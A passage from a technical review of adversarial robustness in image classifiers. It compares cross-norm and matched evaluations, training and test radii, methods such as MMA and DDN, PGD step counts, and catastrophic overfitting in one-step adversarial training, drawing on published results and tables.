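The linear formulas explain why this can work. The squared L2 norm of w is never more than its L1 norm times its largest absolute weight. If a linear classifier's distance to the boundary is at least 8/255 in L-infinity and at least 12 in L1, its L2 distance must therefore be at least

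$$\sqrt{\tfrac{8}{255}\times 12}\approx 0.61$$

which is more than 0.5. Croce and Hein use a slightly sharper version of this bound, from a theorem in their earlier work. For a classifier of any shape, robustness to the same two attacks guarantees an L2 distance of only about 0.22. Networks could in principle fall anywhere above the lower figure, and in these experiments they behaved much more like linear classifiers. When the researchers varied the L1 and L-infinity radii but kept their product fixed, the L2 robustness curves stayed similar, as the linear formula predicts.

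The same study also included a training method that runs all three attacks on each image and keeps the one with the highest loss, which was almost never the L2 attack.

### Changing a model's norm after training

A short period of further training can adapt a model trained in one norm to another. Croce and Hein took a very large model that another team had trained at L-infinity 8/255 and trained it in L2 for three more passes through the CIFAR-10 training images. Its accuracy at L2 0.5 rose from 66.9% to 80.0%. A model of the same design trained in L2 from the start scored 81.7%.

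L2 training improved the L-infinity model's accuracy in L2 but lowered its accuracy in L-infinity from 65.6% to 47.4%. Conversely, three passes of L-infinity training raised the L2 model's accuracy in L-infinity from 43.1% to 58.5% and lowered its accuracy in L2 from 81.7% to 73.5%. In one case, a ResNet-18 trained in L1 and then briefly in L2 reached 69.8% at L2 0.5, about a point above the average for L2 training from scratch.

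Much of the L2 robustness seems to come from earlier robust training. After three passes of the L1 and L-infinity method, a model already trained against L-infinity attacks reached 68.0% accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5. A model with no earlier adversarial training reached only 50.1% after the same three passes, and its clean accuracy dropped from 94.4% to 66.6%.

The label "trained in L2" doesn't fully describe the large fine-tuned model. Most of its training used another norm, but it counts as matched in an L2 test because its final training used the same norm and radius as the test. A paper that reports such a model should describe both stages.

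### Is L2 the better norm to train in?

*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) tests whether training against one kind of attack protects a model against others. The researchers trained ResNet-50 models on 100 of the ImageNet classes and tested them with 32 attacks, drawn from five families at several radii: L-infinity, L2, L1, elastic deformations (which shift pixels smoothly across the image), and a "JPEG" attack that changes the image in the frequency representation used for compression. Each attack tried to make the model predict a particular wrong class, chosen at random.

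One comparison covered L2 training at radii from 300 to 4,800 and L-infinity training at radii from 1 to 16, all on the 0-to-255 scale. The L2 models were slightly less accurate against L-infinity attacks and more accurate against everything else. Against the stronger half of the attacks, the single L2 model trained at 4,800 did about as well as, or better than, L-infinity training with the best radius for each attack.

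On CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein's L2 model was 21 points behind in L-infinity, which is more than "slightly". The radii probably explain part of the difference. Kang and colleagues' L2 radii were 300 times their corresponding L-infinity radii, or 77% of the largest L2 norm an L-infinity attacker could produce on images of that size. On CIFAR-10, an L2 radius of 0.5 is only 29% of the largest L2 norm possible at L-infinity 8/255. So Kang and colleagues trained their L2 models against much larger perturbations relative to the L-infinity radii. The case for L2 also depends on which other attacks are tested, and Kang and colleagues claim only "some evidence" for it.

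In their experiments, training against strong elastic deformations made models more robust to those deformations but less robust to every other type of attack. Adversarial training in one threat model can therefore reduce robustness in another, and a developer who tested only against the attack used in training would see only the improvement.

### A leaderboard of 180 attacks

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. The attacks included L1, L2 and L-infinity perturbations, colour changes, small shifts in pixel positions, and perturbations limited by a learned measure of visual similarity.

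Some attacks are much harder to resist than others, so accuracies from such different attacks can't simply be averaged. Dai and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 against each attack and used its accuracy on that attack as a reference. A model's "competitiveness ratio" on an attack is its accuracy as a percentage of the reference. For example, a model that scores 30% where the reference ResNet-18 scores 60% has a ratio of 50. Models are ranked by their average ratio over all the attacks.

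The top-ranked model was trained in L1, L2 and L-infinity with extra data, and scored 67.76. The second-ranked model was trained only with an L2 budget of 0.5 and scored 65.44. A version of the top model's method without extra data scored lower, at 63.54, even though it was trained in all three norms.

The L2 model also had the advantage of training on a million synthetic images. In a separate experiment with another threat model, Dai and colleagues found that adding a million synthetic images raised the average ratio significantly. The norm may have contributed too, because a model from the runner-up's paper that was trained in L-infinity came seventh. The leaderboard results are not enough to separate the effect of the data from that of the norm.

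Averages also obscure how poorly models do against their worst attacks. When Dai and colleagues ranked the models by their lowest ratio on any attack, the best score was 3.30 out of a nominal 100. Every model did worse than random guessing against at least one attack.

MultiRobustBench classifies evaluations by what the developer knows about the test attacks. It compares the set of attacks that may occur in the test with the set that the training method may use. If the sets are identical, the developer has "full knowledge"; the matched evaluation is the case where both sets contain the same single attack. If the sets only partly overlap, the developer has "partial knowledge", and if they share no attacks, "no knowledge". The paper calls both partial and no knowledge a knowledge mismatch. Every model on its leaderboard has such a mismatch, because none was trained on all 180 attacks.

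These categories are based on comparing lists of attacks, without considering how much the allowed perturbations overlap. A model trained at L2 0.5 and tested only at L-infinity 2/255 would count as "no knowledge", even though every perturbation in that test lies inside the L2 ball used in training. A test at L-infinity 8/255 would fall in the same category, but most of its perturbations could lie outside the ball.

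### Twenty models in four norms

The largest recent comparison on CIFAR-10 is the July 2026 study by Scionis and colleagues. They tested 20 robust models for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet in four norms: L1, L2, L-infinity and L0, which counts how many values the attacker changes. For each model and norm, they measured the smallest perturbation that changed the prediction on each of 1,000 images.

They built their own test from a pool of minimum-norm attacks. A selection procedure repeatedly assigned more passes through the network to whichever attack improved the result most per pass, up to a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image. They chose the combinations of attacks using 17 of the 30 models, and these combinations worked almost as well on the other 13.

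Each model's score is the area under its robustness curve as a percentage of the area under the curve of an imaginary best defence, which has, for every image, the largest distance that any of the models achieved. The area under a robustness curve equals the average distance over all the images, so the method in effect ranks models by average distance. This can differ a lot from ranking them at one radius. A model with a distance of 0.6 on every image has 100% robust accuracy at radius 0.5. A model with 0.4 on half the images and 1.2 on the rest has only 50%, but it ranks higher by this method because its average distance is 0.8.

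The table gives the results for seven of the CIFAR-10 models. The two ResNet-18 models come from one team and the two ResNet-50 models come from MadryLab, so the main difference within each pair is the training norm.

| Model | Training norm | Accuracy at L2 0.5 | L2 rank | L-infinity rank | L1 rank | L0 rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | L2 | 77.1% | 1 | 12 | 2 | 5 |
| ResNet-18 | L-infinity | 65.3% | 13 | 9 | 16 | 19 |
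| MadryLab ResNet-50 | L2 | 70.4% | 5 | 17 | 6 | 14 |
| MadryLab ResNet-50 | L-infinity | 58.6% | 17 | 11 | 17 | 18 |
| Top model in L-infinity | L-infinity | 62.7% | 16 | 1 | 14 | 13 |
| Top model in L1 | L1 | 62.2% | 3 | 16 | 1 | 3 |
| Multi-norm model | L1, L2 and L-infinity | 58.9% | 7 | 15 | 3 | 2 |

Training norm explains much of the order. In the L-infinity ranking, models trained in L-infinity fill the first eleven places. In the L2 ranking, the four models trained purely in L2 and the L1 model fill the first five.

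Scionis and colleagues also used AutoAttack to rank the models at ten radii in each norm. In L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places across the radii. They present this as evidence that rankings at a single radius are unstable.

The evidence on matched L2 evaluation is weaker than it seems, because only four of the 20 models were trained purely in L2. Twelve were trained in L-infinity, two in L0, one in L1 and one in several norms. At least 13 of the 17 models that changed rank were therefore taking a cross-norm test, so the reordering mixes the effect of the radius with that of the training norm. One of the plotted L2 crossings is between the multi-norm model and a model trained in L-infinity, which leads by 70.3% to 58.9% at radius 0.5 but falls behind at some larger radius. Such a crossing does not show how often two L2-trained models would change places.

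The ImageNet results avoid this problem because all ten models were trained in L-infinity. When the researchers varied the L-infinity radius, every model moved at least two places in the ranking. So the ranking can change with the radius even within the training norm, at least in L-infinity.

### Attacks can be weaker outside the training norm

AutoAttack also appears to be more accurate in matched L2 tests than in cross-norm ones, based on results from Scionis and colleagues. At L2 0.5, their largest combination of attacks gave accuracies within 0.1 percentage points of AutoAttack's on all four models trained in L2. On 11 of the 12 models trained in L-infinity, the combination gave accuracies 0.1 to 1.5 points lower than AutoAttack's, so AutoAttack had slightly overstated how far the L-infinity training carried over to L2. The twelfth model scored 0% with both.

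Gaps of this size can change a ranking. At L2 0.5, one of the L-infinity models beat MadryLab's L2 model by 71.1% to 70.3% under AutoAttack, but lost by 70.3% to 70.4% under the stronger combination, a difference of one image in 1,000.

Tramèr and Boneh found a much more serious case on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in which most pixels are black (value 0). They trained a model at an L-infinity radius of 0.3, and it learned to filter out pixel values below a threshold of about that size. An L-infinity attacker cannot raise a black pixel above the threshold, but an L2 attacker can by concentrating the change in a few pixels. PGD fails to find such changes because the gradient is zero until a pixel crosses the threshold, so the model's measured accuracy against L2 PGD was high. Attacks that use only the predicted label, and so need no gradient, cut it to 11.3% at an L2 radius of 2.

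PGD was a sound test in the training norm, where the model was robust, but it may not be sound in another norm. A tester who changes norms therefore has to check the attack again, preferably with at least one method that doesn't use gradients.

### Making radii in different norms comparable

No formula converts an L2 radius into an equivalent L-infinity one, so researchers calibrate the radii by their effect on models, in different ways.

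Kang and colleagues choose a range of radii for each type of attack. At the smallest radius, an adversarially trained model should be about as accurate as an ordinary model is on unaltered images. At the largest, the attack should substantially lower accuracy despite adversarial training, or change the images enough to confuse people. When they deliberately picked mismatched ranges from their own results, the L1 and elastic attacks looked stronger than they were. Even with good ranges, the radii in between may not be comparable across attacks, so they draw only conclusions that hold however the radii are rescaled.

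The competitiveness ratio of Dai and colleagues calibrates each attack separately, by comparing a model's performance with that of a specialist trained for that attack. The average distance of Scionis and colleagues does not require choosing a radius within a norm, and dividing by the ideal curve puts all four norms on a percentage scale. Both measures depend on the models used as a reference. A much better way to train in L1 would therefore lower every existing model's L1 score under either measure.

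### What a cross-norm table can and cannot rank

A cross-norm test measures how far a model's protection extends beyond the norm it was trained for. A hospital choosing a finished image classifier might care mainly about this result, since a real attacker has no reason to stick to the developer's norm. A researcher comparing two versions of L2 adversarial training needs a matched test, which measures how well the training achieved its stated aim, because a model can become more robust in L-infinity while becoming less robust in L2.

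The 2022 results on ResNet-18 show that a cross-norm table can easily give the wrong impression of an overall winner. A reader might divide each accuracy by that of the model trained in the norm being tested, much as Dai and colleagues do, and then average the ratios.

| Trained at | Average over all three norms | Average without L1 |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity 8/255 | 65.8 | 93.5 |
| L2 0.5 | 66.4 | 78.4 |
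| L1 12 | 80.1 | 70.2 |

With all three norms included, L1 training ranks first and L-infinity training last. Without the L1 test, the order reverses. Both columns use the same models and accuracies and differ only in which tests they include. Changing the radii could also affect the ranking, since the L-infinity model would lose less accuracy on the L1 test if the L1 radius were smaller.

Tables of published models have a further problem, because the models also differ in network design, training data and amount of training. The L-infinity model that came within one image of MadryLab's L2 model at L2 0.5 is not evidence that L-infinity training works as well as L2 training at that budget. MadryLab's L-infinity version of the same network scored 58.6%, almost 12 points below the L2 version.

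To compare training methods, a researcher has to use the same training norm and radius for each, and can then add the same cross-norm tests for all. For example, the two ResNet-18 models from one team rank 1st and 13th of 20 in L2, and someone who did not know that they were trained in different norms could easily credit the gap to a better method.

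## Does the training radius have to equal the test radius?

The training radius does not have to equal the test radius. Training at the test radius is usually close to the best choice, but a larger one sometimes gives a higher score, and some methods have no single training radius.

### Training radius by test radius

MadryLab's *robustness* package includes the three L2-trained ResNet-50 models and one trained normally. MadryLab tested each model on unaltered images and against L2 PGD at four radii. The table gives the results for 100 attack steps, each 2.5% of the test radius long. With 20 longer steps instead, the adversarially trained models scored at most 0.54 points higher.

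| Trained at | Clean accuracy | Tested at 0.25 | Tested at 0.5 | Tested at 1.0 | Tested at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 95.25% | 7.34% | 0.14% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 0.25 | 92.77% | 81.19% | 62.13% | 20.66% | 0.46% |
| 0.5 | 90.83% | 82.31% | 70.11% | 40.22% | 4.97% |
| 1.0 | 81.62% | 75.53% | 68.61% | 52.61% | 18.05% |

Along its row, the model trained at 0.5 loses about 21 points between the clean test and its own radius.

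Clean accuracy falls by 2.5 points at the first increase in training radius, by 1.9 at the second, and by 9.2 when the radius goes from 0.5 to 1.0. But at a test radius of 1.0, the model trained at 1.0 scores 12.4 points higher than the one trained at 0.5.

At a test radius of 0.5, the model trained at 0.5 is the most accurate. Accuracy is 8.0 points lower with training at 0.25 and 1.5 points lower with training at 1.0. At a test radius of 0.25, the model trained at 0.5 beats the one trained at 0.25 by 1.1 points. MadryLab used its ordinary training settings for every model and expects that tuning would add a few points, which is enough to change the ranking at either test radius.

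In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) published a second CIFAR-10 grid, using a Wide ResNet and larger radii. They ran 100-step PGD ten times on each model and also tested it on the adversarial examples that PGD had found for 25 other models. An image counted as robust only if all 260 attacks failed.

| Trained at | Clean accuracy | Tested at 0.5 | Tested at 1.0 | Tested at 1.5 | Tested at 2.0 | Tested at 2.5 |
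|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 89.10% | 65.61% | 33.21% | 11.25% | 2.31% | 0.28% |
| 1.0 | 83.25% | 66.69% | 46.08% | 26.05% | 11.92% | 4.21% |
| 1.5 | 75.80% | 62.70% | 48.32% | 33.72% | 20.07% | 9.91% |
| 2.0 | 71.05% | 59.76% | 47.85% | 35.29% | 23.15% | 13.56% |
| 2.5 | 65.17% | 55.60% | 45.76% | 35.76% | 26.00% | 17.27% |

Here training at 1.0 gives the best score at 0.5, by 1.1 points, but clean accuracy is 5.9 points lower. The matched model scores best only at 2.5, where the grid has no larger training radius to compare it with. When Ding and colleagues repeated the training with a radius that grew gradually from zero, the 1.0 model again scored best at 0.5, by 1.8 points.

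The two grids therefore give different best training radii for a test at 0.5. In each grid, the best radius leads by a small margin, and each radius has only one training run. Ding and colleagues also saved the version of each model with the largest average distance to a misclassification, which may not be the version with the highest accuracy at 0.5.

*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, 2026) contains a third set of grids, with budgets from 0 to 8/255. These must be L-infinity limits, because an ordinary CIFAR-10 model scored 0% at 8/255. An L2 perturbation of that length, about 0.03, would leave most images correctly classified. When Ding and colleagues attacked an ordinary model, they found no successful L2 perturbation shorter than about 0.05 for three quarters of the images.

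Hou and Liu trained two network designs on three datasets. Their tests at radii of 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 give 18 comparisons between the matched model and models trained at both smaller and larger radii. The matched model performed best in 12 of them, and the model trained at twice the test radius performed best in the other six. In all three sources, whenever the matched model did not perform best, the model that did was trained at a larger radius.

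### Why the matched radius can lose

The training objective at radius 0.5 is the average worst-case loss at 0.5. If training found the weights that minimise this average over all possible images, no other training radius could give the same network a lower average worst-case loss at 0.5. In practice, training differs from this ideal in several ways.

Robust accuracy depends on how many errors the model makes, while the loss depends on the probability the model assigns to the correct label, so the weights with the lowest average loss may not give the fewest errors.

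A model also usually resists attacks on its limited set of training images better than attacks on new ones, so training at a larger radius may leave a margin of safety for new images. A larger radius may also compensate for weak training attacks. An attack with few steps can miss the worst perturbation, which makes training at a nominal radius of 0.5 slightly easier than the objective requires. Both explanations fit the grids, but none of these experiments distinguishes between them.

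Ding and colleagues give a reason not to make the training radius too large. They define an image's margin as its distance to the nearest misclassified point, and they analyse an update that lowers the worst loss within a fixed training radius.

- If the radius equals the image's margin, the update cannot shrink the margin and generally enlarges it.
- If the radius is smaller than the margin, the update raises a lower bound on the margin.
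- If the radius is larger than the margin, the update raises only an upper bound, and the margin itself can shrink.

Suppose an image has a margin of 0.2 and the training radius is 0.5. An update can reduce the loss from the worst perturbation of length 0.5 while moving the nearest misclassified point closer to the image, from a distance of 0.2 to 0.15. The theorem uses a loss equal to the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score. For the usual cross-entropy loss, the result is approximate.

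After training at an L2 radius of 2.5, 37.8% of 500 tracked training images had margins below 0.05, while others had margins above 2.5. Training had made the model very robust on some images but had improved its robustness little on many others.

### The best radius in linear regression

*On the Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training* (Xing, Song and Cheng, 2021) studies a case simple enough to have an exact formula. The inputs x are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ. The target is a weighted sum of the inputs, with true weights θ₀, plus independent Gaussian noise of variance σ². The model predicts the target with weights θ, and the loss is the squared error.

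Without an attack, the prediction error is Gaussian with variance s² = (θ − θ₀)ᵀΣ(θ − θ₀) + σ². An L2 attacker with radius ε can increase the size of any error by ε‖θ‖₂. Averaging the squared result gives the adversarial loss:

$$R(\theta,\varepsilon)=s^2+2\varepsilon\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\|\theta\|_2\,s+\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_2^2$$

Larger weights can reduce the ordinary error but give the attacker more influence, so the best weights depend on ε. The table gives an example with a single input of variance 1, a true weight of 1 and noise of variance 1. It lists the weight that minimises the formula at each training radius and that weight's loss at a test radius of 0.5.

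| Training radius | Best weight | Loss at test radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 1.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 1.76 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 2.00 |

Training at the test radius gives the lowest loss. Above a radius of about 0.89, the best weight is zero, so the model predicts zero for every input.

The table assumes that training finds the exact minimum for the whole distribution. Xing and colleagues prove that adversarial training with a slightly smoothed attack approaches this minimum if the number of training examples grows much faster than the square of the number of input features. So with enough data, training at the test radius is the right choice in this setting.

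The result fails when d grows much faster than n. The training loss then goes to zero, but the adversarial loss on new data approaches that of a model that ignores its input. Xing and colleagues correct this by penalizing the absolute size of the weights, assuming that most of the true weights are zero. They do not prove that a different training radius would do better.

CIFAR-10 is in neither regime. It has 3,072 inputs and 50,000 training images, so d² is about 190 times n, while d is much smaller than n. The theorem also applies to linear regression, not neural networks, so we cannot use it to determine which radius is best for an image classifier. It does show that the argument for the matched radius depends on having plenty of data.

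### Setting a radius for each image

Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, which Ding and colleagues propose, tries to enlarge each image's margin directly. It treats an image as follows.

1. If the model misclassifies the unaltered image, train on that image without a perturbation.
2. Otherwise, run PGD at the margin recorded for this image in the previous pass. Then search along the direction that PGD found for the point where the prediction changes, and record its distance as the new margin.
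3. If this distance is below a cap, d_max, train on the perturbed image as well as the unaltered one, giving the perturbed one twice the weight. If not, use only the unaltered image.

With a cap of 1.0, images with margins of 0.2 and 0.9 therefore contribute perturbations of length 0.2 and 0.9, and an image with a margin of 1.2 contributes none.

MMA's cap differs from a fixed training radius. Fixed-radius training at 1.0 trains the model to classify every image correctly throughout a ball of radius 1.0, whereas MMA with a cap of 1.0 increases each image's margin until it reaches 1.0. Ding and colleagues usually set the cap above the radius they would use for ordinary adversarial training. With a cap of 0.5, MMA would stop increasing an image's margin once it reached 0.5, leaving no extra margin for a test at that radius. So for MMA, "the same budget" can only refer to the norm and the test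 radius.

At a test radius of 0.5, two MMA models with a cap of 1.0 scored 66.2% and 66.8%. A model trained at a fixed radius of 1.0 scored 66.7%, but its clean accuracy was about five points lower than theirs. MMA was also less sensitive to its setting. Raising the cap from 1.0 to 3.0 lowered the scores at 0.5 to 64.2% and 63.6%, whereas raising the fixed radius from 0.5 to 2.5 lowered the score by ten points.

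A well-chosen fixed radius did about as well as MMA on average. Across clean accuracy and the five test radii, fixed-radius training at 2.0 averaged 41.8%, and the best L2 MMA model averaged 41.6%. The MMA model had much higher clean accuracy (82.1% against 71.1%) but lower accuracy at the largest radii.

### Minimum-norm perturbations with a cap

*Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* describes a similar method built on an attack called DDN. The attack starts with a radius of 1. At each step, it moves along the normalised gradient and rescales the perturbation to the current radius. It shrinks the radius by 5% if the last image fooled the model and increases it by 5% otherwise. After a fixed number of steps, it returns the smallest perturbation that fooled the model.

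For CIFAR-10, the researchers trained a Wide ResNet for 200 epochs on unaltered images, then for 30 more on images perturbed by 100-step DDN, with the L2 norm of each perturbation capped at 1. The model's accuracy was 89.0% on unaltered images and 67.6% against the strongest of three attacks on each image at a test radius of 0.5.

Training perturbations are capped at 1, twice the test radius of 0.5, but many can be shorter than 0.5 because the attack searches for the nearest misclassification. An image with a margin of 0.2 gives a training perturbation of about 0.2, even though the test allows up to 0.5. Calling this "training at radius 1" would overstate the typical perturbation, and calling it "training at 0.5" would be wrong.

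The study compares the model with one by Mądry and colleagues, which scored 56.1% at 0.5. They trained theirs in L-infinity, so the 11.5-point gap also includes the effect of the training norm. Ding and colleagues consider DDN training a version of the MMA idea and found that the DDN model performed much like MMA models with low caps.

### Training over a range of radii

A developer who does not know the test radius can draw a different radius for each training example. Hou and Liu tried this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using L-infinity radii up to 8/255. At a test radius of 8/255, the model scored 39.2%, compared with 43.1% for a model trained only at that radius. At 4/255, it scored 67.0%, higher than the models trained only at 4/255 (65.5%) or only at 8/255 (65.7%).

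Their own method also gives the network the radius as an input. A small additional network, which adds 4.6% to the number of parameters, converts the radius into a scale and a shift for each channel of the main network's internal features, so that one set of weights can behave differently at each radius. On CIFAR-10 with the ResNet-18, this "threat-conditional network" beat the matched model at all four nonzero radii, with 45.2% against 43.1% at 8/255, for example.

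The method did less well on Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, where the larger of the two network designs scored 21.8% at 8/255, compared with 39.6% for matched training. Hou and Liu's claim that their network matches or surpasses a collection of specialised models does not hold for that test.

In this method, using the same budget means training on a range of radii that includes the test radius and giving the network that radius during the test. A real attacker does not announce a budget, so the user has to choose the radius setting in advance. The network's clean accuracy of 93.9% was measured at the setting for radius 0 and its robust accuracy of 45.2% at the setting for 8/255. A fair comparison with an ordinary model would measure both at the same setting.

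These experiments do not show how well the method works in L2. One could test this by applying the same design to L2 radii from 0 to 1.0, for example, and comparing it, at a test radius of 0.5, with training at 0.5 alone.

### Why training at large radii can fail

Ding and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 models at L-infinity radii up to 32/255. Clean accuracy was 61.1% at 20/255 but only 10.9% at 24/255, about what a model would get by giving every image the same label. Increasing the radius gradually from zero over the first 50 passes through the training data raised clean accuracy at 24/255 to 58.4%. In L2, training at radius 2.5 worked without the gradual increase, which added only about one point of clean accuracy.

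Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, saw similar failures with L-infinity perturbations, where the training loss barely fell at large radii. Changing the network design, the optimiser and the learning rate made little difference. Starting from an ordinary model did not help either, but a model already trained at 8/255 reached 75% clean accuracy and 32% robust accuracy at 16/255 after five more passes at that radius.

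Shaeiri and colleagues looked for a reason by calculating the adversarial loss at points on a straight line between a network's initial and final weights. From random initial weights, the loss along this line was bowl-shaped at small radii but not at large ones, so following the gradient might not lead to the good weights. From robust initial weights, it was close to bowl-shaped even at a large radius. The loss along a single line through millions of dimensions is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the success of both remedies.

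Xing and colleagues point to a further problem, which they tested on CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 3.0. When the gradient with respect to the image is close to zero, the attack has no clear preferred direction, and small changes to the weights can make its direction jump. This makes training unstable. They therefore multiply the attack by

$$\frac{g}{\sqrt{g^2+\xi^2}}$$

where g is the L2 norm of the gradient and ξ is a small constant, initially 0.001. If g is 0.01, the attack keeps 99.5% of its length. If g is 0.001, it keeps 71%. Over ten training runs, the smoothed attack gave slightly higher robust accuracy and much higher clean accuracy. It also means that some training perturbations were shorter than the stated 3.0.

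Accuracy at a large radius can be low even when the optimisation succeeds. In the linear example above, the best model gives the same output for every input once the radius is large enough. The distance between photographs also limits accuracy. At radius 3.0, the balls around Risse and colleagues' closest pair of CIFAR-10 images from different classes overlap, so no classifier can label every point in both balls correctly.

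The results of Ding and colleagues at 24/255 show how hard it can be to tell these explanations apart. In a matched test, the model that had failed to train scored 9.69% and the one trained with a gradually increasing radius scored 9.66%. The second model was far more accurate on unaltered images and at smaller radii, but the matched test did not measure this.

Apparent success at a very large radius can also result from a weak attack. Shaeiri and colleagues managed to train models on MNIST at L-infinity radii of 0.5 and above. At these radii, an attacker can turn every image the same shade of grey, so accuracy above chance under attack means that the attack missed perturbations that work.

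### May a method tune its training radius?

The argument for allowing the two radii to differ is that a claim of robustness at 0.5 is about the finished model. Users have no reason to care which perturbations the developer trained on, just as they have no reason to care about the learning rate. A rule that fixes the training radius at 0.5 would also be hard to apply to MMA and DDN, which do not have one.

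Requiring the training radius to equal the test radius can also make the baseline too weak. In Ding and colleagues' grid, at a test radius of 0.5, fixed-radius training scores 65.6% with a training radius of 0.5 and 66.7% with a training radius of 1.0. The two MMA models with a cap of 1.0 score 66.2% and 66.8%, so both beat the first baseline but only one beats the second. Under the equal-radius rule, MMA would appear to offer an improvement that ordinary adversarial training can largely match by using a training radius of 1.0.

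The argument for requiring the two radii to be equal is that the training radius also controls the trade-off between robust and clean accuracy. Raising it from 0.5 to 1.0 gained 1.1 points of robust accuracy but lost 5.9 points of clean accuracy, which would count as an improvement in a ranking by robust accuracy alone. Tuning also requires a full training run for every radius, so a team with more computing power can try more of them. If the team uses the test images to choose the best radius, part of its lead may be luck.

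A fixed radius also makes it easier to find the cause of an improvement. If a researcher introduces a new loss function and doubles the training radius at the same time, they cannot tell from the result which change helped.

A comparison of finished models should let developers tune the training radius, provided that every method gets the same number of attempts, the developers choose the radius on images outside the test set, and they also report clean accuracy. A comparison of two loss functions should use the same training radius for both, and ideally repeat the test at other radii. In either case, testing a model at 0.5 after training it at 1.0 is a cross-radius evaluation, and a paper that calls the model "robust at 0.5" should state both radii.

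## How many attack steps are needed in training and in testing?

The number of steps needed depends on the model. Training with one attack step per update can leave a model with almost no robustness, and using several steps usually prevents this. Testing needs enough steps that adding more no longer lowers the model's accuracy under attack, though a different attack may still lower it further.

### How far PGD can travel

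Each L2 step of PGD has length α before projection, so K steps cover a distance of at most K × α. A ball of radius 0.5 is 1.0 across, so the step size α determines whether PGD can reach all of it in 10 steps.

With α = 0.05, the 10 steps cover 0.5 in total. An attack that starts at the unaltered image, in the centre of the ball, reaches the surface only if every step points in the same direction. One that starts at a random point near the surface can't reach the opposite side.

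With α = 0.125, the ten steps can cover a distance of up to 1.25, which is enough to get from any point in the ball to any other. Starting from the centre, the attack can reach the surface in four steps, which leaves six to search for a better direction. Each step along the surface turns the perturbation by about 14 degrees, so six steps can turn it by about 84 degrees. A step of 0.05 turns it by only about 6 degrees.

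More steps do not always mean more travel. Foolbox's 50 default steps cover 0.625 at this radius, while Torchattacks's 10 cover 2.0.

Long steps can also miss harmful perturbations, because PGD can jump back and forth over a region narrower than α. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use both a longer and a shorter step size in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*. They run PGD with step sizes of ε/4 and ε/10 (0.125 and 0.05 at a radius of 0.5), from five starting points each, and keep the most damaging result.

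### One-step training and catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training takes the least compute when it uses a single attack step. For L-infinity perturbations, this step is usually the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel value by the full radius in the direction that raises the loss. The L2 version, FGM, moves the image along the gradient itself.

One step is enough if the loss is nearly linear throughout the ball, because the gradient at the image then points to the worst perturbation. But training can make the loss less linear. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021) show this in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* with a variant of ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 using FGSM at L-infinity 8/255. Around the 13th pass through the data, its accuracy against FGSM suddenly rose while its accuracy against 10-step PGD collapsed.

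This sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks is called catastrophic overfitting. The model had overfitted to the FGSM attack, and its accuracy against FGSM rose on the test images as well as the training images. In ordinary overfitting, by contrast, a model does well on the training images but badly on new ones.

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) trained such a model at 8/255 and tested it with FGSM steps of different lengths. Accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. The model had learned to classify images correctly near the points where the training attack landed, but not at some points closer to the original image. True robust accuracy can't rise as the radius grows, but accuracy under FGSM can, because FGSM tries only one perturbation of one length.

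A tester who attacked this model with FGSM at 8/255 would use the same norm and radius as in training, but would report a high score for a model with almost no robustness.

Most of this evidence comes from L-infinity. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that the collapse is less common in L2. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) shows that it can still happen there. The researchers gave CIFAR-10 images artificial features that helped to identify the class, then trained with FGM. The model collapsed at an L2 radius of 1.5 once these features were informative enough, but at 1.0 it did not collapse with any of them.

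The radius may therefore explain part of the difference between the norms. An L2 radius of 1.5 is about the length of an L-infinity perturbation that changes every value by 7/255, and the usual L2 radius, 0.5, is a third of that. One-step training is probably safer at L2 0.5 than at L-infinity 8/255, but a developer who uses it should still check the model regularly with a multi-step attack, because the collapse can happen within one pass through the data.

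### Remedies for catastrophic overfitting

As an early remedy, Wong and colleagues started the single step from a random point near the image. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) found in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that this does not prevent the collapse. They argue that the random start helps mainly by making the perturbations smaller. They also produced the collapse in a network with one convolutional layer and a few filters, so it does not require a large model. Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a term to the training loss that penalizes differences between gradients at different points in the allowed set. They tested it with L-infinity perturbations.

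SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, changes the step size during training. It compares the gradient before the step with the gradient after it and summarises the result as a number v, averaged over recent batches. If the loss is linear along the step, v is 1. The more the loss curves, the lower v usually gets. The maximum step size for the next batch is

$$\alpha^*=\min\left(\alpha_{\max},\ \frac{0.02}{1-v}\right)$$

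At a radius of 8/255, α_max is 16/255. If v is 0.9, the formula gives 0.2, so the maximum step is capped at 16/255. If v is 0.5, the maximum step is 0.04, or about 10/255. SORA then draws a separate step size for each pixel value, between 0 and this maximum. It needs no extra gradient calculations, because training already computes almost everything that goes into v.

SORA had its largest advantage on images where other one-step methods failed. On PathMNIST, a medical image dataset, it scored 35.5% under AutoAttack at L-infinity 8/255, compared with 1.9% for N-FGSM, an earlier remedy that adds more random noise. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the gap was only three points (18.6% against 15.5%). On CIFAR-10, SORA used the largest allowed step for almost all of training, so adapting the step size made little difference there.

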